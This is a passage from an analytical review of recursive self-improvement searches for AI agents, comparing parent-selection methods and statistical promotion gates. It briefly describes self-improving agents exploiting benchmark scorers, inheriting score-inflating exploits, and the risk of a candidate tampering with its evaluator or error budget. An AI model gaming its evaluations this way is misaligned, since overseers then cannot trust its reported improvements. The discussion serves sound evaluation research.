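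None of the five studies tested this explanation by varying the feedback and measuring the effect on unseen tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues withheld the test results from AHE in one experiment, which turned its average gain of 2.1 points into a loss of 0.8, but they measured both figures on the search tasks. The single-level experiment with HyperAgents comes closest, because it changed only the variety of the levels. In Combat, the search that reused one level achieved about a fifth of the gain on new levels.

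## Does a higher benchmark score mean a better self-improver?

If a fixed meta agent writes all the new agents, the score only has to measure how well an agent does the tasks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), agents write their own successors, and the search also uses the score to choose which agents do so. The search therefore uses the score as a measure of both how well an agent solves tasks and how well it produces better agents.

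The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at solving benchmark tasks also gets better at editing agents. In *Hyperagents*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain that the two skills should improve together because both are coding. They call this a limiting assumption and doubt that it holds outside coding. For example, learning to write better poems doesn't teach an agent to edit its own code.

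Even in coding, the benchmark tests only part of what self-improvement requires. In the DGM, a fixed diagnosis step proposes each change, and the agent only implements it. A high score on SWE-bench suggests that an agent can edit a codebase well, but not that it could work out what to edit.

STOP relies on a similar assumption when it has an improver rewrite itself, although Zelikman and colleagues caution that skill at improving other code does not necessarily carry over to the improver's own code.

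### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang and colleagues built the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, around the possibility that skill at benchmark tasks differs from skill at self-improvement. A high-scoring agent may have children that never improve on it, while the best agent in the search may descend from a mediocre one. They call this the metaproductivity-performance mismatch.

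Their alternative to the agent's own score uses its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Let T be the current archive and a an agent in it. If the search modifies a next and then continues until its budget runs out, it ends with a larger archive T_B, in which a has the clade C(T_B, a). The clade-level metaproductivity (CMP) of a is

CMP(T, a) = E[U(the agent that the search would pick from C(T_B, a))]

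Here U is an agent's average success on the benchmark tasks, and the expectation is over all the ways the search could go. Suppose agent A solves 40% of the tasks and none of its descendants solves more than 42%, while agent B solves 30% but has a great-grandchild that solves 55%. A search guided by scores would rank A higher, while one guided by CMP would rank B higher.

The search can't observe future descendants, so HGM estimates CMP from those that already exist:

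estimate(a) = tests passed in a's clade / tests taken in a's clade

If an agent passed 3 of 10 tests and its two children passed 9 of 20 and 15 of 30, the agent's own score is 30%, but its estimate is 27/60, or 45%.

To choose a parent, HGM draws a random value for each agent from a distribution based on its clade's results and takes the agent with the highest value. Clades with few tests have wide distributions, so their agents can still be chosen. After each test, HGM either runs another or creates a new agent. It tests agents that are doing well more often, so the best agents in a clade count for more in the estimate.

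### How well do scores predict descendants?

Wang and colleagues ran searches with the DGM, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and HGM. For the agents in each search, they correlated the highest score reached by any of an agent's descendants with the quantity the method uses to choose parents. For the DGM and SICA, they used the agent's own score. For HGM, they used the clade estimate, but left out the agent's own tests and the branch containing the top descendant, because the estimate would otherwise include the result it was meant to predict.

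| Correlation | DGM | SICA | HGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, weighted | 0.285 | 0.444 | 0.778 |
| SWE-bench, unweighted | 0.406 | 0.444 | 0.512 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.383 | 0.274 | 0.626 |
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.357 | 0.274 | 0.873 |

The weighted figures give more influence to predictions based on more tests. A correlation of 0.285 means an agent's own score accounts for about 8% of the variation in its descendants' best scores, while 0.778 corresponds to about 61%.

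The comparison is weaker than it looks from these numbers. SICA tests every agent on all 60 SWE-bench tasks, and its run broke down after 360 tests, so its SWE-bench correlation is based on about six agents. Each method's correlations also come from the agents its own search produced. Wang and colleagues could have compared the two predictors on the same agents by computing both from HGM's records, without running more tests.

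Noise alone can make a score look like a poor predictor. In the earlier example of the winner's curse, only 22% of the variance in scores came from real differences between agents. Even if true performance predicted the descendants' success perfectly, the measured score's correlation with that success would be only √0.22 ≈ 0.47. The real spread between agents may be larger than in that example, but some of the mismatch is probably measurement error and not a difference between coding skill and self-improvement skill. The clade estimate has an advantage simply because it uses more tests.

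HGM also gives more children to agents with high estimates. An agent with thirty descendants has more chances of a lucky top score than an agent with two, so a high estimate helps produce the high maximum it predicts. The DGM also favours high scorers, but its selection rule makes agents that already have many children less likely to be chosen.

Parallel testing also distorts scores, because easy tasks finish sooner. Wang and colleagues noticed that many new agents in HGM passed their first ten tests before their accuracy dropped. They report that this bias almost disappears after 50 tests, but their formula for the best descendant sets no minimum number of tests.

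### What Theorem 1 assumes

The theoretical case for CMP is a link to Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, which relies on proofs instead of test scores. According to Theorem 1, a search that knew the true CMP of every agent could implement a Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

- Only the final agent counts, and the search earns no reward before it ends.
- An agent's utility is its performance on the evaluation tasks. Its expected result on a task does not depend on the time of the test or on earlier events.
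- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
- Each self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.

The proof also assumes that the machine has full knowledge of the utility function and of its own finite budget. At each step, the machine chooses whether to keep a parent or its child. The agent it keeps produces the next child, and the machine can never return to an agent it has dropped, so the final agent must come from the clade of the agent it keeps now. An agent's CMP therefore equals the expected final utility of keeping that agent, and the machine only has to keep the agent with the higher CMP, or the parent if there is a tie.

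HGM can only estimate CMP. True CMP concerns the best agent a clade will eventually contain, while HGM's estimate is an average over the tests that the clade's current members have taken. Wang and colleagues don't prove how close HGM comes to the ideal machine.

The assumption about utility matters most for overfitting, because it makes the benchmark score the goal. If an agent found an exploit like the column of predictions in STOP and passed it on to its children, its CMP would be very high, and under this assumption the ideal machine would be right to keep the agent. The theorem does not establish whether the score measures ability.

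### HGM's results

Wang and colleagues gave each method the same starting agent and a budget of 800 tests on small search sets. For SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the changes to the agent and GPT-5-mini solved the tasks. Two Qwen models filled these roles for Polyglot.

| Agent | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Run broke down | 25.4% | 572 |
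| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM beat the DGM by two tasks on each benchmark, assuming the Polyglot percentages are out of 59 tasks, which they fit exactly. The DGM's three runs on Polyglot also differed by two tasks, so a lead of this size could be due to chance. All these scores come from tasks that the searches used. HGM saves a lot of time, but it also runs many steps in parallel, so it isn't clear how much of the saving comes from choosing better parents.

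A larger run used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests. It started from a better agent and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%, a gain of 8.2 points. Wang and colleagues then tested the evolved agent on SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks, 93 of them also used in the search. On the 207 new tasks, the starting agent solved 34.8% and the evolved agent 40.1%, a smaller gain of 5.3 points.

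About two thirds of the gain carried over, but 5.3 points is only 11 tasks. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 4.7 points, so the true gain could be close to zero or as large as on the search tasks. SWE-agent, a coding agent designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer than the evolved agent.

With GPT-5, the evolved agent solved 57% of all 300 tasks. The best officially checked entry on the leaderboard, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 56.7%. Wang and colleagues describe this as human-level performance that transfers to another model, but they report no score for the starting agent with GPT-5. The result shows that the evolved agent works well with GPT-5, but not how much of its improvement carried over to the new model.

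### Letting agents rewrite the improver

Unlike HGM, which changes how the search picks parents, Zhang and colleagues' DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H) changes what the parents can edit. It replaces the DGM's fixed diagnosis step with a meta agent that can rewrite both itself and the task agent, which does the tasks. The two agents form a single program called a hyperagent. The language models, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

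In coding, the extra freedom made little difference. Over five runs, the median score on the 50 Polyglot search tasks rose by 20.0 points, and the score on the full benchmark rose by 18.3 points to 26.7%. The DGM had gained 24.0 and 16.5 points. These similar gains fit the assumption that coding skill is most of what a coding agent needs to improve itself, but they could also occur if neither system got much better at improving itself.

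Zhang and colleagues then ran one search on two other kinds of task. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In robotics, it writes a reward function, the code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The agent wrote rewards for walking forward during the search, but in the held-out test it had to write rewards for raising the robot's torso as high as possible. The table shows median test scores over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

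| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| DGM-H with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the gain in skill. Zhang and colleagues point out that the starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. One evolved agent kept notes on its accuracy for accepted and rejected papers, and those figures imply that about half the papers had been accepted. An agent that guessed at random in the right format would therefore score about 0.5.

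The robotics result is better evidence of transfer, because a reward for walking does not teach a robot to jump. DGM-H's agents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted DGM's agents often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall. DGM-H's lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant in either domain, but DGM-H needed no manual adaptation.

### Measuring the improver separately

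A better task agent doesn't prove that the meta agent has improved. To test the meta agent separately, Zhang and colleagues freeze it, give it a task agent and let it produce up to k new versions. They choose the best version on validation tasks and define

imp@k = test score of the best new version − test score of the original task agent

They measured this with k = 50 on a new domain, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The transferred agents in the table come from DGM-H's searches on paper review and robotics.

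| Meta agent | Task agent | imp@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Initial | Transferred | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Transferred | Initial | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Replacing the meta agent raised imp@50 from 0.0 to 0.620, with the initial task agent and 50 rounds in both cases. This is direct evidence that DGM-H had produced a better improver. Meta agents from the hand-adapted DGM had an imp@50 of 0.0 in the new domain, although their task agents had done well in the old ones.

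It is unclear how general the new skill is. The initial task agent again scored zero because of its output format, so much of the 0.620 may come from noticing and fixing that fault. The transferred meta agents tracked scores and kept a memory of earlier attempts, which would help with this. Maths grading also resembles paper review, since in both the agent reads a long text and returns a single verdict.

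DGM-H made much smaller gains when it started from ProofAutoGrader, a grader that already worked. With a transferred meta agent and 200 rounds, it raised accuracy from 0.670 to 0.700 on the test set and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark. The transferred agents' early advantage also shrank in a longer search. When the meta agents could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, searches from transferred agents reached 0.640 and searches from the initial agent reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant.

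### How many studies test the recursion?

Few researchers compare improvers in this way. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) searched the preprint server arXiv for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants in October 2026. Of the 173 records they found, 114 described an improvement loop that the researchers had run and evaluated. In 90 of these, the researchers called their own system recursively self-improving. Chen and colleagues recorded the claims and experiments reported in each study.

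Of the 90 studies, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not been used for any selection, and 22% evaluated at least two complete runs of the loop. The 60% is probably too high, because an AI assistant did the first round of coding and tended to give studies too much credit. In a random sample that a person coded independently, the share was 45%. A third reader settled 177 disagreements over that sample and agreed with the person in 174.

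Twenty-six of the 90 studies claimed to have produced a better improver. An independent coder classified the comparisons they reported:

| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improver, same starting system, matched budget | 4 |
| Earlier and later improver, same starting system, budget not stated as matched | 3 |
| A loop with a changing improver against one with a frozen improver | 7 |
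| Another comparison, for example with a different method | 9 |
| None | 3 |

Only the four studies in the top row test directly whether the later improver is better. In one of them, STOP, the rewritten improver helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. In another, MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points to a system, while the original added 4.9 to an identical copy.

The DGM paper compares a changing improver with a frozen one, but this comparison doesn't isolate the improvers' skill, because the two loops soon produce different agents and some agents are easier to improve than others. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two systems that both score zero. Any improver would add 0.1 to the first system's score and 0.8 to the second's. If an early improver works on the first and a later one on the second, the later improver seems better by 0.7, although both improvers are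 equally good.

CMP has the same ambiguity. An agent may have successful descendants because it is good at editing agents, or because it has an obvious fault, such as a clumsy file editor, that any competent editor would fix. The difference doesn't matter if the goal is only to find a good final agent, but it means that the correlations in the HGM paper can't show that an agent with a high CMP is a better self-improver.

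Chen and colleagues judged that the original transfer test in *Hyperagents* did not meet their standard, because it transferred the task agent along with the meta agent. A later version of *Hyperagents*, which was not available to them, includes a test that transfers only the meta agent.

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI tested this directly. An evolved research agent and one designed by engineers each ran three new searches from the same starting point. The two sets of searches reached 0.780 and 0.782. Three runs per agent can't rule out a small difference, but there is no sign that the evolved agent's gains on outside benchmarks made it a better improver.

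### Does predicting descendants reduce overfitting?

HGM's estimate makes the choice of parents less dependent on luck. For an agent that solves half its tasks, a score from 60 tests has a standard error of about 6 points. A clade with 600 tests would have a standard error of about 2 points if the tests were independent. But HGM still chooses the final agent by that agent's own results, so the final score can be too high.

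All 600 tests use the same 60 tasks. Pooling the tests averages out the randomness in the model's replies, but not the effect of inherited code that happens to suit those tasks. Such code raises the score of the whole clade. Likewise, an inherited exploit that adds b points to every agent in a clade adds b points to the clade's estimate, and the larger number of tests makes the advantage easier to detect. HGM would then favour agents that inherit the exploit more reliably than a search guided by single scores.

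Choosing parents by CMP is therefore mainly a more efficient way to optimise for the same scorer. The gain on new SWE-bench Lite tasks suggests that some of what HGM finds is useful elsewhere, but the paper on the Mendel Gödel Machine, a rival system for evolving coding agents, reports a less favourable result. On the held-out benchmark SWE-bench Pro, a scaffold evolved by HGM lost 3.4 points, while one evolved by the Mendel Gödel Machine gained 10.0.

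Wang and colleagues ran only HGM's agent on the new SWE-bench Lite tasks, not agents from the DGM or SICA. Running all three methods on half of SWE-bench Verified and testing their final agents on the other half would show whether HGM has a smaller optimism gap. A fair comparison would also need several runs of each method, because their search scores differ by only a few tasks.

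## How can a search reuse a benchmark without being misled by it?

Good agent tasks are scarce. A search with 80 rounds and 50 new tasks in each round would need 4,000 tasks, eight times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. Most searches therefore reuse the same tasks. To make this safer, researchers have proposed limiting the information the search gets from each test, requiring stronger evidence before promoting a design, and replacing the tasks or the scorer during the search.

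### Two older tools

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the reusable holdout in *Science* in 2015. An analyst works freely with one dataset, while a program controls access to a second, held-out one. Whenever the analyst asks for a score, the program compares the scores on the two datasets. If they roughly agree, it returns the score from the open dataset, which the analyst could have computed anyway. If they disagree, it returns the held-out score with random noise added.

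The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of any single task on the score. On a benchmark of 10,000 tasks, each task moves the score by 0.01 percentage points, so a little noise is enough. With only 50 tasks, each one moves it by 2 points, and noise large enough to hide that also hides most real improvements.

In the same year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder, a method for public leaderboards in machine-learning competitions. It publishes a new score only if a submission clearly beats the previous best, and otherwise repeats the old one. The vote among 80 arbitrary rules would have failed under the Ladder, because it depended on knowing whether each rule had scored above or below half, and the Ladder would have returned the same number for nearly all 80 submissions.

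### A gate that returns only its decision

REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution), which Sun and colleagues proposed in September 2026, never returns a score at all. It works as follows:

1. Before the search starts, the team draws n evaluation tasks at random and locks them away. The search also has development tasks, which it can use in any way it likes.
2. In round t, the proposer (the meta agent, in a design search) writes K candidates.
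3. REUSE runs every candidate on all n evaluation tasks and compares its results with those of the current system, task by task.
4. If at least one candidate passes a statistical test, REUSE promotes the one with the largest measured gain among those that passed.
5. The proposer learns which candidate REUSE promoted, or that it promoted none. The scores and logs stay hidden.

For tasks marked pass or fail, REUSE uses a paired sign test. It ignores tasks on which the candidate and the current system have the same result. Let n₊ be the number of tasks that only the candidate solves, n₋ the number that only the current system solves, and M = n₊ + n₋. If the candidate is no better, its chance of winning any one of these M disagreements is at most one half. The p-value is therefore the probability of at least n₊ heads in M tosses of a fair coin:

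π = P(Bin(M, ½) ≥ n₊)

The candidate passes if π is small enough. How small depends on an error budget, which shrinks during the run. In round t, after p earlier promotions, each candidate gets

δ = α w_t v_p / (C(t−1, p) K^(p+1))

with w_t = 1/(t(t+1)) and v_p = 1/((p+1)(p+2)). Here α is the error probability that the team accepts for the whole run. In the main experiments, half of δ is the threshold for the sign test, and the other half pays for a lower bound on how large the improvement is.

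The weights w_t add up to 1 over all rounds, which accounts for testing many times. One factor of K accounts for picking the best of K candidates within a round. The binomial coefficient C(t−1, p) and the other factors of K account for adaptive reuse.

To see why, suppose K = 1 and the development data and all the proposer's random choices are fixed in advance. What the proposer writes then depends only on the record of past decisions. If there has been one promotion before round 3, it happened in either round 1 or round 2, so there are two possible records. Each record leads to one candidate for round 3. Both candidates could have been written down before the evaluation tasks were drawn, so an ordinary test is valid for each. Because it isn't known beforehand which candidate the run will produce, REUSE divides the error budget between the two.

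In general, there are C(t−1, p) ways to distribute p promotions over t−1 rounds, and K^p ways to choose which candidate won each time. Adding up the error over all rounds, records and candidates gives

Σ_t Σ_p C(t−1, p) K^p · K · δ = α Σ_t w_t Σ_p v_p ≤ α

This is the reasoning behind the description-length bound, applied to the record of decisions instead of the agent's code. Ten promotions can be arranged across 79 rounds in about 1.4 trillion ways, so the record takes about 40 bits, compared with up to 450 bits for eighty scores.

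The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a true improvement. The sum of the lower bounds is then also a valid lower bound on the total improvement. The theorem assumes that the evaluation tasks are independent draws from the target distribution, unrelated to the development data, the starting system and the proposer's randomness. It also assumes that the proposer learns about these tasks only through the promotion decisions.

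### What 50 tasks can prove

Suppose a search the size of the DGM's used REUSE with 50 tasks, one candidate per round and α = 0.05. In round 1, δ is 0.05 × ½ × ½ = 0.0125, and the sign test uses half of that, 0.00625, as its threshold. If the new and old designs get different results on 20 tasks, the new one must win at least 16 of them, because 16 wins give a p-value of 0.0059 and 15 give 0.021.

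| Round | Earlier promotions | Threshold for the sign test | A result that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00625 | 16 wins, 4 losses |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0021 | 17 wins, 3 losses |
| 80 | 0 | 0.0000019 | 20 wins, no losses |
| 80 | 1 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 27 wins, no losses |
| 80 | 10 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 66 wins, no losses |

In round 80, after ten promotions, no result on 50 tasks would be good enough. Even if a design that solved all 50 replaced one that solved none, the p-value would be 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, still too large to pass. The requirement is already severe in round 1. Sixteen wins and four losses are a net gain of 12 tasks, or 24 percentage points, as much as the DGM gained on its 50 Polyglot tasks in the whole run.

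A search can save its budget by testing less often. If it compares candidates on development tasks and submits only the most promising one, t counts only the rounds in which it queries the evaluation set. A design submitted in the fourth such test, after three promotions, would need 19 wins in 20. Using more tasks also reduces the net gain a design needs. Suppose a new design's results differed on 120 of the 300 SWE-bench tasks that the DGM never used, the same proportion as 20 out of 50. It would need 75 wins in the first test, a net gain of 10 points instead of 24.

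The guarantee would not apply to the DGM as published at any size, because the DGM breaks the second assumption. The model o1 reads logs and private tests from the same tasks used to score the agents, and those scores determine which agents become parents. To meet the assumption, the DGM would have to take its logs from one group of tasks and promote agents based on their scores on another, for example 200 open tasks and 300 locked ones. The first assumption is also doubtful for a public benchmark. If the tasks were in the language model's training data, as OpenAI found for several models and SWE-bench Verified, then neither the starting agent nor the proposer is independent of the evaluation set.

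Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of threshold rules, the required evidence must grow at roughly this rate. Their proof constructs a proposer that attaches a meaningless feature to each genuine small improvement. When a candidate is promoted, the proposer learns that the attached feature happened to look good on the evaluation tasks. It collects these lucky features and finally submits a candidate that combines them, which has no real advantage but scores well enough to pass. The vote among 80 rules works the same way. A language model is unlikely to search like this, so a team that uses REUSE accepts a stricter evidence requirement to guard against a kind of proposer it will probably never face.

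### The test on forest-cover programs

Sun and colleagues did not test REUSE on agent scaffolds. They used the small machine-learning programs that classify forest cover. Each program was a list of eleven settings, such as the type of model and its learning rate, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed changes to at most two of them at a time. They compared eight promotion rules and judged every promotion on 50,000 examples that no rule ever used. The results with 2,000 evaluation examples include these:

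| Rule | True gain (points) | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Optimism gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of K | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 |
| DGM-style | 3.89 | 6.4 | 34 | 0.06 |
| Paired test at 5%, every time | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Error budget split evenly over all tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 |

REUSE made 97 promotions, none of them false, and ended with about the same true gain as the best-of-K rule, which always promotes the candidate with the largest measured gain. The DGM-style rule had almost no optimism gap, but only because it made little progress. This result doesn't show how well the DGM itself would do, because the experiment used only its way of choosing parents.

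REUSE also searched differently from the other rules, so its results don't show that certainty comes without a tradeoff. All proposers could see scores on 20,000 development examples, but only REUSE used them to build up a draft and submitted it once it looked clearly better. In ten runs with the same settings, it queried the evaluation set only 4.3 times per run on average. When a variant of REUSE queried that set every round, it made just 1.0 promotions per run, fewer than the rule that splits its budget evenly. The large development set, ten times the size of the evaluation set, therefore probably explains most of the difference between 7.02 and 2.35 points.

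In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues weakened the filter by cutting the development set to 500 examples and letting through every candidate that looked even slightly better. With 10,000 evaluation examples, REUSE's final test rejected all nine submitted candidates that brought no true improvement, and all 47 of its promotions were true improvements. Without the test, the search made six false promotions in ten runs. The final gains with and without the test did not differ significantly.

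REUSE's provable gain is also much smaller than its actual gain. With 2,000 examples, the sum of its lower bounds averaged 0.92 points, against a true gain of 7.02. A separate bound that compares the final system directly with the first averaged 3.10 points. Even with this bound, a team could prove less than half of its system's gain to an outsider.

### What does a false promotion cost?

In the forest-cover experiment, the worst false promotion under the best-of-K rule lowered accuracy by only 0.89 points, and later promotions made up for the loss. A bad setting is easy to undo when there are only eleven settings. In agent code, later changes build on earlier ones, so a harmful edit may be much harder to remove. In a recursive search, a harmful edit can also make the agent worse at writing its successor.

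*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) ran a search in which there was little to gain. Small Qwen models answered school maths questions while another model proposed edits to their prompt, and each edit was scored on the same 40 questions. Accepting every edit that raised the score led to between 13 and 21 changes per run. When these changes were checked on 120 other questions, 72 to 100% were classed as false promotions, depending on the model. The smallest model lost 4.9 points, while the largest lost nothing even though all its promotions were false. False promotions waste effort and clutter the design, but they lower performance only for some agents.

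These counts somewhat overstate the problem, because a change with no real effect has about an even chance of looking harmful in a finite check, and a change with a very small benefit has nearly the same chance.

### PACE

PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation), the remedy that ZayxShawn proposes, uses a series of bets to decide whether to promote a new design. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets only on tasks where the old and new designs get different results. Each time, it bets half its current stake on the new design, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. PACE promotes the new design as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the new design is no better than the old one, the bets are at best fair, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

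Eight straight wins are enough for promotion, because 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6. After 20 disagreements, 16 wins are enough, the same as for REUSE in round 1. But PACE requires no more wins in round 80 than in round 1. Its 5% limit applies to each decision separately, so false promotions can still add up over a long run.

The limit also assumes that the bets are fair, but adaptive reuse can make them unfair. If a candidate contains hints about the 40 questions, it has a better than even chance of winning a disagreement on them, even when it is no better on new questions. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem does not cover reuse across rounds and treats that case as an empirical question.

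ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so that removing it was the one large improvement available. PACE removed it and accepted no other change. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 57 points under both PACE and the greedy rule, but PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations because it stops early. With a milder handicap worth 18 points, the greedy rule recovered all 18 and PACE only 14. PACE can miss a small improvement because it produces few extra wins, so the questions can run out before the stake reaches 20.

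In the forest-cover experiment, Sun and colleagues imitated PACE with the paired test at 5%. With 2,000 examples, only 4 of the test's 193 promotions were false. With 10,000 examples, 3 of 243 were false, and the test's true gain of 7.23 points was the highest of all eight rules. A search that has a large evaluation set and can tolerate an occasional mistake may not need a stricter test.

### Statistical Gödel Machines and the demand for fresh evidence

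*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the error for the whole run, as REUSE does. Its framework, SGM, replaces the proof in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with a statistical certificate. The search freezes its candidate before collecting new evidence to confirm it. SGM caps the error probability of the k-th attempt at α_k, and these caps must add up to no more than the total error budget. With a budget of 0.05, one valid choice is α_k = 0.05/(k(k+1)).

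This formula has no binomial coefficient because a frozen candidate can't have adapted to tasks that nobody has drawn yet. At the 80th attempt, the limit is 7.7 × 10⁻⁶, which 17 straight wins would satisfy. REUSE would require 66 after ten promotions. Nearly all of that difference comes from reusing the same tasks.

Fresh tasks have a price too. For one simple test, Wu and colleagues show that a true gain of μ will pass with probability at least 1 − β if the number of new tasks exceeds

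n = (2/μ²) (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²

For an 80% chance of confirming a 20-point gain, this requires about 510 tasks in the first attempt and 1,100 in the 80th. Confirming a 5-point gain would require 8,100 tasks in the first attempt. More powerful statistical tests need fewer tasks, but a single confirmation could still use up most of SWE-bench Verified.

SGM allows a search to draw again from a fixed pool, as long as it draws at random after freezing the candidate. The certificate then applies only to performance on that pool. For an agent tuned on 50 tasks, it would confirm that the agent's higher score on those 50 is not just a lucky run of the model. It would not show whether the agent does better on other tasks.

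The guarantee also depends on how the team runs the tests. The candidate must not be able to change the evaluator, the access controls on the confirmation data or the record of the remaining error budget. Failed and interrupted attempts must count against the budget, since a search could otherwise restart until a candidate passed by chance.

### Gates on real scaffolds

The closest test of such gates on agents is *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* by Gao, Qi and Cui (2026). They let a search edit a scaffold's reasoning, routing, memory and workflow for 30 rounds. They tested the scaffold with two language models on HotpotQA, DROP and the programming problems of APPS. The promotion rules used 200 validation examples per benchmark, and the researchers measured the results on another 300 examples. The table shows averages over the six combinations of model and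 benchmark, each with five runs.

| Rule | Gain on test examples (points) | Promotions that did not improve the test score | Improving candidates that the rule accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| SGM, first version | 0.0 | none made | 0.0% |
| SGM, second version | 2.8 | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% |

The two versions of SGM, which use different statistical tests, made three promotions in total in 60 runs. REUSE was not part of the comparison, but with 200 examples and a guarantee for the whole run, it would have the same difficulty unless it submitted candidates very rarely.

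Gao and colleagues propose TRUST, a method that accepts far more new scaffolds than SGM because its requirements are weaker. It requires evidence that a new scaffold is not worse by 10 points or more, rather than proof that it is better. It also limits the expected share of mistakes among the promotions, rather than trying to rule out any mistake in a run. With the experiment's settings, the theorem allows up to 30% of promotions, on average, to lose 10 points or more, but the actual results were much better.

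TRUST's treatment of adaptive reuse is also weaker than REUSE's. TRUST raises its acceptance threshold slightly whenever it might draw a task it has already used. This correction is valid if reuse inflates a bad candidate's score by no more than a chosen amount, which was 2 points in the main experiment. Gao and colleagues have no way to determine the right amount from the data. REUSE doesn't require this guess, but it has to hide the scores from the proposer.

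The greedy rule did better than its share of bad promotions suggests. It gained more than TRUST in two of the six combinations, including 36.2 against 31.5 points on DROP with the DeepSeek model. TRUST gained 1.2 points more on average, but that difference is about as large as its standard error. The gates did make the searches steadier. The greedy rule's largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 8.5 points, compared with 0.3 for TRUST. So for a team that only wants a good final agent, a gate is worth less than the count of false promotions suggests. It matters more if people use the agent during the search, because temporary declines then affect them.

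### Sealed audits and refreshed tasks

A team can also let the search overfit and measure the overfitting afterwards. It sets aside some tasks, uses them neither in the search nor to choose the final design, and then runs the starting and final agents on them once. For the DGM, such a test on the 300 unused tasks of SWE-bench Verified would have measured a score near 50% with a standard error of about 3 points.

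An audit shows how much of the total gain is real, but not which promotions were false, and it comes too late to prevent them. It also loses its value if a team responds to a disappointing result by adjusting the search and auditing again on the same tasks, because the team has then begun to select designs by their audit scores. Sun and colleagues make the general point that hiding scores is not enough if decisions based on them still reach the search. The hidden evaluation in AIRA2 also let information through, because its agents saw the scores, though never the labels.

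Using new tasks in every round keeps the search from adapting to a reused benchmark, but the best candidate may still have won by luck, so the search still needs a gate. It also has to run the current system on every new batch, because a higher score on a different batch could come from easier tasks rather than a better design. With one candidate per round, this doubles the number of runs. ZayxShawn rejects the approach for most searches because they rarely have a steady supply of new labelled data. It suits games and other domains where a program can generate tasks, but it is laborious for software repairs, where somebody has to find real issues and check the tests.

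A compromise is to draw each batch at random from a larger pool. If the pool holds 2,000 tasks and each round uses 50, each task appears in two of 80 rounds on average, so a hint about any one task rarely helps. TRUST's correction for reuse grows with the share of the pool that earlier rounds have used.

### Evaluators that change with the agents

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues let the search change the scorer. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine, which builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, improves both the agents that do tasks and the agents that judge their work. A judge that was demanding at the start may later accept everything, and the search can then no longer distinguish good agents from better ones.

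If judges could change at any time, an agent might score higher only because its judge had become more lenient. The system therefore keeps judges fixed between checkpoints. At a checkpoint, a challenger replaces the current judge if it better predicts the known answers on a fixed set of examples. The comparison uses a cautious estimate, a lower confidence bound, so that a challenger is less likely to win by luck.

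After replacing a judge, the system erases every score the old judge gave. In a control experiment that kept the old scores, a new judge hardly changed the ranking of the agents. Erasing the scores requires the system to evaluate many agents again. If it replaced judges after every evaluation, this extra work would grow with the square of the search budget. Each gap between checkpoints is therefore twice as long as the last, which keeps the extra work proportional to the budget.

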